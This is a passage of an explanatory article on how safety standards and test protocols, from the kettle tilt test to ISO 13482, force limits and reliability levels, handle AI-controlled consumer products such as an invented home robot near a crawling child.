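# Safety test protocols for AI-controlled consumer products

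## What is a safety test protocol, and what changes when AI controls the product?

A safety test protocol is a set of written instructions for a test that helps decide whether a product, such as a kettle, toy or car, is safe enough to sell. It specifies which item to test, how to set up the test, what to do to the item, what to measure and which result counts as a pass (the pass criterion). Most protocols are part of a standard, which is a published set of requirements or methods agreed by a committee of interested parties. The opening pages of Standards Malaysia's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2005), the Malaysian edition of a worldwide standard, describe a typical arrangement: committees with a balance of producers, users and consumers develop the text by consensus, and its use is voluntary unless a regulator makes it mandatory.

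Standards bodies must now also deal with products controlled by artificial intelligence (AI), such as household robots, talking toys, and cars that brake or drive themselves. Their next action depends on what their sensors detect. Engineers design ordinary product tests by working out the worst conditions in advance, but they can do this much less reliably for AI-controlled products.

### Hazard, harm and risk

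Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), wrote for people who draft standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the boiling water in a kettle. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether something goes wrong during that exposure, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. A one-year-old, for example, is less able to avoid harm because they cannot read a warning or step aside.

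Safety in this vocabulary is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so some risk always remains. The agreed safety level, which the guide calls tolerable risk, is the remaining risk that those who set the standard accept, and they derive the pass criteria from it. According to the guide, "safe" means protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm, though the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards. A committee can write tests only for hazards that somebody has recognized. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, which is use that the maker did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour, including the behaviour of children.

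The guide also advises drafters to write numerical requirements that a tester can check. Its example is a mobile machine that must stop within a stated distance when travelling at 20 km/h. A requirement such as "The brakes shall be adequate" would leave each laboratory to make up its own test.

### The tilt test for household appliances

IEC 60335-1, the IEC's general standard for household appliances, includes a test of whether an appliance tips over too easily. For a kettle, the test works as follows.

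The item tested is one kettle, which represents every kettle of the same design (a "type test"). The set-up is a draught-free room at 20 °C ± 5 °C, with a board for the kettle to stand on. The kettle stays unplugged, with its cord lying on the board in the least favourable position. The stimulus is the board's slope, 10° to the horizontal. The procedure is to stand the kettle on the board in any normal position of use, either empty or holding whatever amount of water makes it least stable, up to the capacity in the instructions. The measurement is a visual check of whether the kettle has overturned, and the pass criterion is that it has not.

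Because a kettle contains a heating element, the tester then repeats the test at 15°. The kettle can fall over at this angle without failing, but the tester then runs the standard's heating test with the kettle lying overturned. It fails if its surroundings get too hot, for example if the wooden floor of the test corner warms by more than 150 °C.

These details come from the 2001 edition as amended in 2004, in the text that Standards Malaysia adopted. The 10° angle was still in use in June 2024, when the laboratory Guangzhou Certitek Testing Services included it in its checklist for a vending machine. The IEC published *Amendment 1* to the standard's 2020 edition in 2025.

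A good test gives the same result when the same laboratory repeats it and when another laboratory runs it. The first property is called repeatability and the second reproducibility. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one where the procedure, operators, equipment, operating conditions and place stay the same and the measurements are repeated within a short time. For reproducibility, JCGM lists different places, operators and measuring systems. A manufacturer could rerun a test that wasn't repeatable until the product passed, or look for a lenient laboratory if the test wasn't reproducible. The tilt test does well on both counts because a 10° slope is the same in every laboratory.

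### Why a few tests can stand for all use of a kettle

People don't normally use kettles on a 10° board, and the standard's general requirement is much wider than that test. Appliances must cause no danger in normal use, even when people are careless. The committee's position is that an appliance that passes the relevant tests has generally met this requirement. That is a large extrapolation from a handful of trials to years of use in millions of kitchens, but it is mostly reasonable for a kettle because the physics is simple.

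A rigid object on a slope tips over once its centre of gravity no longer lies above its base. If the centre of gravity is at height *h*, and the edge of the base is a horizontal distance *b* from the point directly beneath it, the object tips at the angle θ for which

tan θ = *b* / *h*.

A kettle with *b* = 7 cm and *h* = 10 cm tips at about 35°, so it passes easily. A kettle that stays upright at 10° will also stay upright on any gentler slope, so one trial at 10° covers them all. In a straight-sided kettle, adding water first lowers the centre of gravity and then raises it again. Ignoring slopping, the worst case is therefore either an empty kettle or a full one, and two trials cover every level in between.

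The standard's general conditions repeatedly require the "most unfavourable" option, whether for the appliance's position, its switch settings or the supply voltage. Testers can apply this requirement because they know, or can quickly find out, which position, setting or voltage is worst.

The same method partly covers electronics. Testers simulate faults one at a time, such as an open circuit at a component's terminals or a short circuit across a capacitor. For a fault inside a chip, including a microprocessor, they consider every output signal the chip could produce, except those that can be shown to be unlikely. There is also an annex for evaluating software intended to prevent hazards, but the method starts from a list of parts that can break.

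When people's behavior is hard to test, the committee can also limit what the standard covers. CENELEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2016), the European standard for kettles and other appliances that heat liquids, generally does not cover children playing with the appliance or very young children using it. Instead, a kettle's instructions must tell the owner to keep it and its cord out of reach of children under eight, which an adult can do because a kettle stays where someone puts it.

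### A home robot in a flat with a one-year-old

The next example is an invented robot that carries cups and laundry around a flat where a one-year-old crawls. All the figures below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to calculate with.

| Property | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Body | 25 kg, 1 m tall, on a base 50 cm square with a wheel at each corner |
| Load | Up to 5 kg: a laundry basket, or a tray of cups, some holding hot tea |
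| Top speed | 0.5 m/s, a slow walk |
| Sensors | Forward-facing colour and depth cameras 80 cm above the floor; a laser scanner sweeping level at 20 cm; a contact bumper |
| Delay from child in view to start of braking | 0.3 s |
| Braking | 1 m/s², gentle enough to keep the cups upright |
| Users and bystanders | Two adults, the child, and visitors who have not read the manual |
| Child's crawling speed | 0.3 m/s |
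| Use | 20 trips a day, about 7,300 a year |
| Encounters | The child is in the robot's path once a day, 365 times a year |
| Flat | 70 m², with rugs, toys on the floor, and light from a dim night light to low sun |
| Number sold | 100,000 |

The robot's body is no harder to test than a kettle. If its centre of gravity when loaded is 50 cm above the floor, it tips at about 27° and would easily pass the tilt test. Testers can check its brakes with a test like the one for the mobile machine in the ISO/IEC guide. At top speed, it travels 15 cm during the delay before braking and another 12.5 cm while braking, 27.5 cm in all. That takes 0.8 seconds, during which a child crawling straight towards it covers 24 cm. To avoid a collision, they must therefore be about 52 cm apart when the child comes into view.

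This assumes that the robot recognizes the child promptly. If recognition takes one second longer, the necessary gap grows to about 1.3 m, even if the brakes work perfectly. Safety therefore depends mostly on recognition, where the reasoning that worked for the kettle starts to fail.

One reason is that the robot's behaviour is learned. Developers trained a model on example images instead of writing rules for what a crawling child looks like, and nobody can tell from the model which new images it will get wrong. This makes it hard to say which test conditions are "most unfavourable". Dim light is probably worse than good light, but low sun on a pale floor could be worse than either, and a child half under a patterned blanket could be even worse. Breaking the components one at a time can miss these errors, because the model can label the child as laundry while every part is working as designed.

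Small changes can also have large effects. Suppose the model gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for "child ahead", and the robot stops when the score is above 0.5. If the child turns its head and the score drops from 0.52 to 0.48, the robot keeps driving. A kettle's tipping angle shifts gradually as the water rises, so a tester can trust the levels between two passes, but a robot that passes two trials may still fail in conditions between them. Designers can reduce the problem by combining several images before the robot acts, or by letting the laser scanner stop it regardless of the camera model's score. These measures help, but a child lying flat may be lower than the scanner's beam.

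The hazard also depends on the surroundings. If the child crawls out from behind a sofa 40 cm ahead of the robot, the two collide even with perfect recognition, because the robot needs 52 cm to stop. If the sofa were elsewhere, the same robot with the same software would be safe on that trip. A factory can fence off a robot or train the staff around it, but ISO/IEC notes that such controls, while often possible at work, might not be possible at home. Telling the owner to keep the robot away from the child would be a poor substitute, since the robot sometimes moves toward the child.

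Unlike a kettle's design, the robot's software can also change after someone buys the product. The maker can send an update overnight, but the test result strictly applies only to the version that the laboratory tested.

Ordinary tests are still useful for the robot. The guide ranks inherently safe design above guards, and guards above warnings, so a designer who follows it might cap the speed at 0.2 m/s whenever the robot is in a room the child uses. The stopping distance then falls from 27.5 cm to 8 cm, and any laboratory can check the cap with a tape measure and a stopwatch. The cap is probably the cheapest safety measure available, but it doesn't address the hot tea, and it still depends on the robot's judgement about whether the child uses a room.

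### The 2021 staff report of the US product safety agency

Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) held an online forum on these problems in March 2021, which more than 200 people attended. In May they published *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), which the Commission itself had not reviewed or accepted. The staff were concerned about system failures, about dangerous interactions among the system, its user and the environment, and about products that change as they adapt to data and receive updates over the air.

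One proposed framework is built around four questions: whether the product contains AI, what the AI does, how it affects consumers given the ways they can be expected to interact with it, and whether the next version is still safe and reliable when the system learns.

Students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who helped the staff work on the first question, proposed that a product is capable of AI if it has data sources, algorithms, computation and connections. The home robot meets this definition. Taken literally, the definition also covers an internet-connected thermostat that follows one fixed rule, which suggests that the screen would include many products that raise none of the difficulties above.

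Of the four questions, only the fourth does not arise with a kettle. CPSC staff expected continual change to make incidents hard to replicate consistently, and speakers at the forum had made a similar point about examining a product after an accident. If the robot runs over a child's hand on Monday and updates itself on Tuesday, an investigator on Wednesday may be testing a robot that behaves differently. The staff proposed measuring how far a product has changed against parameters set beforehand, but did not suggest any values. The four questions help sort products and direct attention, but a laboratory could not run them as a test because they specify no set-up, stimulus or pass criterion.

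The staff were fairly confident about the agency's legal powers. No statute in 2021 directed the agency to regulate AI as such, but a consumer product that contains AI is still a consumer product, so it falls under the agency's authority. For now, they preferred to work on voluntary standards and listed several already under way, including one for consumer robots. They also expected the agency to have too few staff with AI expertise.

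A second forum followed, on testing and evaluation. The agency announced it in a notice listed in Justia's *Consumer Product Safety Commission January 28, 2022* (2022). That August, the agency's chief technologist wrote a follow-up report. As summarized in Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Report Outlines Steps for AI/ML Safety Reviews* (2022), it turned the four questions into four steps: screen products for AI, assess what the AI can do, analyze whether it contributes to a hazard, and monitor whether it "evolves beyond safe parameters". The chief technologist urged the commissioners to consider these steps in their plan for the following year.

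The AI strategy that CPSC issued in August 2026 covers the agency's own use of AI, including office assistants for staff, the analysis of injury data and the screening of imports. It calls for enhanced testing of the agency's high-impact AI before deployment and throughout operation, but it sets out no programme for testing the AI inside consumer products.

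## Which standards cover AI-controlled consumer products today, and what do they test?

No single standard covers all AI-controlled consumer products. Different documents cover laundry-carrying robots, robot vacuum cleaners, robot toys and cars; those for cars include UL 4600 and the United Nations driving rules. The closest match for the laundry-carrying robot is ISO 13482, which ISO published in 2014 for "personal care robots" and has been revising since 2021. Laboratories have detailed instructions for testing such a robot's body, but much less detailed ones for testing whether it recognizes a child.

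### How a committee makes a standard

The members of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Experts from member countries write the text of a standard in a working group, and the national bodies later vote on it. The stages below follow ISO's stage codes.

| Stage | What happens | Example from robotics |
|---|---|---|
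| Working draft | A working group writes the text | ISO/WD 25874, on safety rules common to service and industrial robots |
| Committee draft | The committee's members comment, in as many rounds as they need to agree | ISO/CD 25785-1, on self-balancing industrial robots |
| Enquiry | All ISO members have 12 weeks to comment and vote | Revision of ISO 13482, August to November 2024 |
| Final draft | All ISO members vote yes or no over two months | Revision of ISO 13482, registered in July 2025 |
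| Publication | ISO issues the standard | ISO 13482:2014 |

ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, is responsible for all of these. Its newest project in the table reached the working-draft stage in April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry *Robotics — Safety requirements*.

ISO lists 33 participating members of TC 299, all of which must vote at the enquiry stage. Under ISO's published rules, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If none of the 33 abstains, at least 22 countries must approve. An approved draft then goes straight to publication, according to Standards Norway, unless the committee's leaders add a final-draft vote, as they did for ISO 13482.

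Work on revising that standard began in November 2021, according to DIN's *Robotics*, and the revision was still moving into final approval in May 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). In those four and a half years, the maker of a home robot could have replaced its camera model dozens of times. Genorma, an online catalogue of standards, shows that comments on the committee draft closed in September 2023 and the enquiry vote closed in November 2024. ISS gives July 2025 as the date the final text was registered. The catalogue entry for the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, lists it as a draft in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition is still current.

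### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if following the standard would adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to follow it. Congress made the voluntary toy safety standard, ASTM F963, mandatory in 2008, but it has done nothing similar for home robots.

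European Union product laws set broad safety requirements and leave much of the detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write or adopt a standard, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A maker can choose not to follow the standard, but must then show in some other way that the product meets the law.

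The enquiry draft of the revised ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has one annex linking it to the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 and another linking it to the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that have "self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning. A robot that kept learning to recognize children after its sale would probably need such an assessment. It is less clear whether a robot would need one if its model stopped learning in the factory.

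The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, including risk management and human oversight. AI that acts as a safety component of a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment under one of the product laws listed in the Act. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules apply to such products from 2 August 2027 and to other high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 August 2028 and 2 December 2027 respectively, partly because the supporting standards were late.

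### What ISO 13482 asks of the maker

The current edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types of robot. "Mobile servant robots", which include the home robot, fetch and carry, "physical assistant robots" support a person's body, and "person carrier robots" transport people. For each type, the standard describes the significant hazards and requires that the risks be reduced to an acceptable level through safe design, protective measures and information for the user. The standard was written without complete, internationally recognized data on how hard a robot may bump into someone before it causes pain or injury, so contact limits were a weak point from the start.

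The revision covers "service robots" in homes and workplaces. It no longer covers robots that carry people, and it adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. Most of its clauses on hazards end with a part on verification and validation, which explains how to check that the safety measures work. One of these clauses, less than two pages long in the 2024 draft, covers "autonomous decisions and actions" and would apply to a robot that mistakes a child for laundry.

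The draft has far more on the reliability of safety functions, such as stopping for an object. How reliable a function must be depends on the maker's estimates of how severe an injury could be, how likely the dangerous event is and whether the person could avoid it. Tea spilled by the home robot could scald the child badly, the child is in the robot's path every day, and a one-year-old can do little to get away. The stopping function would therefore need a high reliability rating.

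Engineers developed these ratings mainly for systems that fail because of a fault, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. The ratings are less suited to a learned camera model, which can fail to detect a child without any fault. A high rating for the electronics would not reveal this problem.

According to the draft's introduction, a maker can also depart from the listed measures if it carries out a risk assessment to determine what protection the robot needs instead. This flexibility is useful because a committee cannot foresee every design, but it also means that two makers can both follow ISO 13482 and end up with quite different levels of protection.

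### The test methods in ISO/TR 23482-1

Most of the instructions that a laboratory could follow are in a companion document, ISO/TR 23482-1, which ISO (2020) issued for use with the 2014 edition. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and adds no requirements. The maker uses its own risk assessment to decide which tests the robot needs and with what parameters, and on that basis can also choose tests and parameters that are not in the document.

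In all tests, the robot is complete and fully charged, the room is between 10 °C and 30 °C with a relative humidity of no more than 80%, and the floor gives a good grip (a coefficient of friction between 0.75 and 1.0) unless the maker specifies otherwise. Where applicable, testers use the worst-case operating conditions. The environmental conditions set for all tests do not include lighting, which would matter far more than humidity to the home robot's cameras.

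The first test in the document checks for live electrical parts that a user could touch. The tester pushes artificial "test fingers" against the robot, using a device that measures or limits the force, to find which parts are accessible, and then measures the voltage at those parts with a voltmeter. The robot passes if it meets the ISO 13482 requirement on contact with live parts. Testers do this on a new robot and again on one that has been through a typical lifetime of use, which is about 36,500 trips if the home robot lasts five years.

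Another test measures surface temperature, and its criterion depends on how long somebody touches the surface. The revised ISO 13482 refers to ISO 13732-1, a standard on hot surfaces, which puts the burn threshold at 51 °C for bare metal touched for one minute and 48 °C for any material touched for ten minutes. The maker therefore has to judge how long a child might lean against the motor housing.

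The tests of whether the robot stays upright while moving are more elaborate and fill about twelve pages. Testers make the robot brake and accelerate, drive down a slope at top speed, turn on the slope, go up and down a step, and cross a gap. The tests share a set of pass/fail criteria. For the home robot, the maker would have to choose a step and a gap like those in the flat, such as the edge of a rug and the metal strip under a door.

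The document also has a method for measuring the distance at which a robot stops for an obstacle. The contents list includes a principle, an apparatus and a procedure for this test but no pass/fail criteria, although a separate annex has guidance on evaluating results. A universal criterion would be hard to write because a safe distance depends on the robot's speed and on what is moving towards it. The home robot's 27.5 cm, for example, is ample in an open room but can be too much beside a sofa that hides the child.

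The choice of obstacle can also decide the result. If the maker's risk assessment considers only standing people, an upright post would be a reasonable obstacle, and the laser scanner, which sweeps the room 20 cm above the floor, would detect it every time. If the assessment includes a child lying on the floor, the obstacle should be a dummy perhaps 15 cm high. The scanner's beam would pass over the dummy, so detection would depend on the camera model. The same robot could pass the first test and fail the second, and the maker's risk assessment determines which one the laboratory runs.

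"Object identification" is the only method under the heading for the reliability of autonomous decisions. It is the test most directly relevant to whether the robot can tell a child from a pile of laundry, yet its description takes up less than a page and again has no heading for pass/fail criteria. The maker would have to decide which objects to show the robot, in what light and how often, and what error rate to accept.

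In 2020, ISO warned that laboratories had not widely used or evaluated these methods. There were too few test facilities for a formal round robin, in which several laboratories test the same item and compare results. As a result, the reproducibility of even the simple methods was unknown.

### UL 3300 and ASTM F3463-26

UL 3300 is an American and Canadian standard for robots that provide services, communication, information, education or entertainment. ULSE's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024) covers the safety of the "robotic function", meaning what a robot does as a robot. Any other function must first meet its own standard, so a robot that doubles as a loudspeaker must also be safe as a loudspeaker.

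It is unclear whether the home robot falls under UL 3300. The scope includes commercial robots that run without a trained person stepping in, and ULSE, which publishes the standard, gives restaurants, grocery stores and banks as examples. The scope mentions the home only to exclude robots that treat, steady or move people. The committee seems to have had businesses in mind more than homes, but a maker could probably have the robot certified, since carrying laundry is not one of the excluded uses.

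UL 3300 includes considerations for "vulnerable persons", including young children, older adults and people with disabilities. It also has guidance on gaps in AI training. ULSE's *Making Robots Safer for Everyone, Including People with Disabilities* (2025) explains that a robot might bump into wheelchairs and walking canes if developers didn't include them when training its vision system. This guidance is informative, so a maker can be certified without following it.

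The *Standard Guide for Ensuring the Safety of Connected Consumer Products* (F3463-26), from ASTM International, another American standards organization, applies to almost anything in the home that connects to a network, including toys, baby monitors, door locks and washing machines. The current version, from May 2026, explicitly mentions products that use AI. It gives guidelines for assessing the hazards of remote updates, signal loss and AI use, and calls for makers to document how connectivity could affect a product's safety.

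F3463-26 is a seven-page guide intended for use alongside the standard for the product itself. For the home robot, the part on remote updates is the most useful, since an update can invalidate earlier test results. The maker still has to find the relevant product standard, decide what to test after an update and judge the results. The guide defines safety narrowly, as freedom from unreasonable risk of physical injury or illness caused by contact with the product, its energy or its chemicals. This definition does not easily cover a talking toy that gives a child dangerous advice.

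### Toys and robots that can fall over

Robot toys are outside the scope of ISO 13482:2014, the 2024 draft of its revision, and TC 299 as a whole. UL 3300 leaves them to toy safety standards if the manufacturer identifies the product as a toy and intends it only for children's play. The manufacturer's description can therefore determine which tests apply. Two companies could sell similar four-legged robots that follow a child around the flat, one as a toy and one as a home companion, and face different requirements for the same behaviour. Robot vacuum cleaners also have their own standards.

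A second gap concerns robots that have to balance. ISO's TC 299 is drafting a standard for them, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO/CD 25785-1), but it is for workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes household robots and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for those. The draft was at the committee stage when ISO listed it.

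Because a two-legged robot has to balance, cutting its power could make it fall on someone, whereas the four-wheeled home robot comes to a safe halt. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, gives an average weight of 66 kg and an average height of 163 cm for current humanoids. If such a robot's centre of gravity drops by 70 cm in a fall, the fall releases about 450 joules. The home robot has less than 4 joules of kinetic energy when fully loaded and at top speed.

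The study group found three things missing from existing standards: a way to classify humanoids, tests of their stability, and guidance on how they interact with people. It wants ASTM to lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. The group regards stability as the main obstacle to wider use. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a separate presentation by Prather, proposes classifying robots by their abilities, use and risks instead of by their appearance. Prather works for ASTM, which would gain work from these proposals, but ISO's exclusion of household robots from its draft on balancing supports the finding that stability tests are missing.

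China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a national "standard system" for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a physical body) in late February 2026. Robotics and Automation News (2026) lists its six parts: foundational standards, neuromorphic computing (computing modelled on the brain), limbs and components, system integration, applications, and safety and ethics. Such a system is a framework for organizing individual standards, and a laboratory would need those standards, with their procedures and pass criteria, before it could test a robot.

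### Jae-Seong Lee's criticism and the committee's case

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, told IEEE Spectrum in May 2026 that the revision of ISO 13482 avoids the hardest problem, which is that safety depends on the robot and the person together. The robot changes what people do, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee accepts that ISO covers hazard identification, risk assessment and intended uses, and that related guidance mentions unpredictable robots and wrong decisions. But in Lee's view, the standard has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise from their interaction.

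The flat with the one-year-old illustrates Lee's point. If the child discovers that the robot stops whenever someone crawls in front of it, and makes a game of this ten times a day, the number of encounters rises from 365 to 3,650 a year. If the robot fails to stop in the same small share of encounters as before, the expected number of collisions also rises tenfold, although the robot has not changed. A laboratory test that places a dummy in front of the robot would not reveal this increase.

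Lee argues that restricting the robot to well-defined conditions is not much of a solution, because people buy a home robot to work among children, visitors, pets and clutter. Lee also asks whose behaviour the committee treats as normal when it writes requirements. A robot designed around a healthy adult's walking pace may be unsafe for someone who moves slowly or is easily confused.

According to the introduction to the committee's 2024 draft, risks vary with the type of robot, its purpose and the way people install and operate it. That is a good reason to rely on risk assessment, because a single limit on speed or distance could be needlessly strict for one robot and too lax for another. The draft has clauses on mental stress, physical contact during interaction and whether people are aware of the robot. It includes example methods for evaluating braking distance and robots that board lifts.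 Makers are also told to consider whether standard data, such as how fast people approach a machine, suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

Lee's complaint about enforcement applies to governments, since ISO cannot enforce anything. Lee's complaint about test methods is stronger. A clause on awareness or stress requires the maker to consider the problem, but without a procedure and a pass criterion, two laboratories could reach opposite conclusions about the same robot. The committee could write a test for some of these effects. For example, testers could observe families with a prototype for several weeks and count how often a child approaches it. Such a study would be slow and need careful supervision, and its results might not hold for other families.

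Lee's other criticism is that older people, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the working groups. The public record mostly supports this. TC 299 has formal links with four organizations (two robotics associations, the engineering association IEEE and a world federation of engineers), none of which represents consumers or older people. However, the committee exchanges documents with committees on assistive products and assisted-living technology, and national bodies are supposed to consult a wide range of people in their own countries before voting on a draft.

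In *How Robotics Safety and Design Shape Human Trust* (2026), Paul Yu, an engineer at the testing company Intertek and a member of the service-robot group, includes older people walking slowly and children suddenly running among the situations that a service robot must handle safely. This is somewhat reassuring, but an 85-year-old may notice mistakes in an engineer's idea of how people that age react to a robot.

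Money and time explain part of the imbalance, because companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, while consumer groups have few people to send. Giovannini (2023), speaking for ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, counted more than 125,000 experts from business in the European system. EU grants to the organizations that represent consumers and other under-represented groups were about €4 million a year. ANEC argues that business proposals often focus on the average consumer and overlook children, older people and people with disabilities, sometimes unintentionally. ANEC has a clear interest in making this argument, but the difference in numbers is large.

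UL 3300 is one example of how wider committee membership can change a standard. Its committee included J. Bern Jordan, a University of Maryland researcher who specializes in making technology accessible to older and disabled people. Jordan told ULSE that an earlier draft dealt with vulnerable persons only in an annex. After discussion, the committee moved those considerations into the body of the standard.

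## How safe must a product be to pass, and who decides?

Once a committee has agreed whom a product must protect, it must also agree how safe the product must be for them. Existing rules express this level of safety as a limit on physical contact, a failure rate for a safety function, a comparison with a careful human, or a total rate of injury or death. The same home robot could pass under one of these measures and fail under another.

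### Force and pressure limits

Robots that share a workspace with factory staff sometimes bump into them, so ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, limits the force and pressure of contact for each region of the body. As Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), ISO kept these limits unchanged in its 2025 standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-2.

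*GentleHumanoid* (2025), a paper on a humanoid robot that hugs people, gives a pressure limit of 120 newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²) on the chest and 160 N/cm² on the back or shoulder. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) gives a force limit of 280 N for a brief collision, roughly the weight of a 28 kg object. Limits for contact lasting less than half a second are at least twice as high as those for slow, sustained contact, such as a robot pinning somebody against a wall.

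A product has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. A force of 280 N spread over a patch 4 cm by 4 cm produces a pressure of 17.5 N/cm², which is within the pressure limit. On a corner with an area of 1 cm², the same force produces 280 N/cm², which exceeds even twice the chest's pressure limit.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, Zanella and colleagues treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. When the spring is at its most compressed, both masses are moving at the same speed, and the spring has stored the kinetic energy that they have lost. The peak force is then

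*F* = *v* × √(*k* × *m*₁*m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)),

where *v* is the speed at which the two approach each other, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses.

The home robot weighs 30 kg with a full load. This calculation assumes that the child weighs 10 kg, that the child's whole body moves on impact, and that the stiffness is 25 N/mm. If the robot hits a child who is sitting still at its top speed of 0.5 m/s, the peak force is about 217 N, which is within the 280 N limit. If the child is crawling towards the robot, the closing speed is 0.8 m/s and the force is about 346 N, which exceeds the limit. If a one-year-old can tolerate only half as much force as an adult, the closing speed would have to stay below 0.32 m/s. Because the child crawls at 0.3 m/s, the robot would need to have almost stopped before the collision.

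Halving the adult limit for children is a guess, because the limits come from tests on adults. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy people and recorded the pressure at which each person first felt pain. According to the project summary from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the volunteers were 18 to 66 years old, 57 were men and 40 were metal workers.

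Sources disagree about how much of ISO/TS 15066 these measurements support. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, write that the existing limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. Slides from Behrens's institute, Fraunhofer IFF (2019), separate values verified on volunteers from unverified values taken from the literature. The most likely explanation is that the Mainz data support the pressure limits for slow contact, while the force limits and the allowance for brief impacts have weaker support. The institute has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a probe to produce better limits, but these people were also of working age.

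According to the slides, the rules also did not allow any impact to the head or neck. A factory can often prevent such impacts by keeping a robot arm low. A crawling child would probably hit the home robot head first, and a skull is stiffer than a chest, so the real force could well be higher than the figures above.

ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products and places that the public or non-working adults can enter. The maker of a home robot may still borrow its limits, because the standard for personal care robots lacked complete data of its own, but the maker would be applying them to people the committee deliberately excluded.

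As a shortcut, the final draft of ISO 10218-2 also counted any contact with a blunt robot moving at less than 0.25 m/s as safe. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) objects that a heavy enough robot exceeds the force limits even at that speed. A speed limit is easy to test, but it protects people only if the robot's mass is also limited.

The limit also depends heavily on whether "safe" means free from injury, pain or discomfort. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 mark roughly where pain begins, whereas *GentleHumanoid* aims for comfort. It caps the robot's force at between 5 and 15 N and cites rehabilitation studies that recommend pressures below 13 kilopascals. The ISO chest limit of 120 N/cm² is 1,200 kilopascals, about 90 times as high, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a hug presses on a much larger area than a test probe.

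### Reliability levels for safety functions

A force limit applies once contact has happened. To prevent contact, the robot needs a function that stops it in time. Machinery standards set the agreed safety level for such a function as a maximum rate of dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when needed, whether or not anyone gets hurt. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, while IEC 61508 and related standards use safety integrity levels (SIL).

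| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | a | none |
| 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | b | SIL 1 |
| 1 in a million to 3 in a million | c | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | d | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | SIL 3 |

Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the components, the duplication in the design and the share of faults that self-checks catch. The required level depends on the maker's risk estimates. Under ISO 13849-1, a risk of serious injury that the person can hardly avoid requires level d if exposure is rare and brief, and level e if it is frequent or long. The child is in the home robot's path once a day. One maker might call that rare and another frequent, and their permitted failure rates would differ by a factor of ten.

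A committee can remove some of this freedom by setting the levels itself. According to IDEC, a manufacturer of industrial controls, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform.

These rates leave out the mistakes of a learned camera model, which could be far more frequent than faults in the electronics. Suppose the home robot runs for two hours a day, encounters the child once in that time, and its model fails to detect the child in 1 encounter out of 1,000. The model would then miss the child once every 2,000 operating hours. Electronics at the bottom of level d fail dangerously once in a million hours, so the model would miss the child 500 times as often as the electronics would fail dangerously.

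### The "competent and careful" driver

Regulators have tried to set the required safety level for automated cars by comparing them with a human driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods on motorways and similar roads without driver input. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex gives two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable.

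In the first model, when a car in the next lane cuts in, the driver notices once it has drifted more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the two cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². At 60 km/h, this driver would travel about 19 m before the brakes came on and about 42 m in total before stopping. If the model driver avoids the crash in simulation, the automated system should avoid it too.

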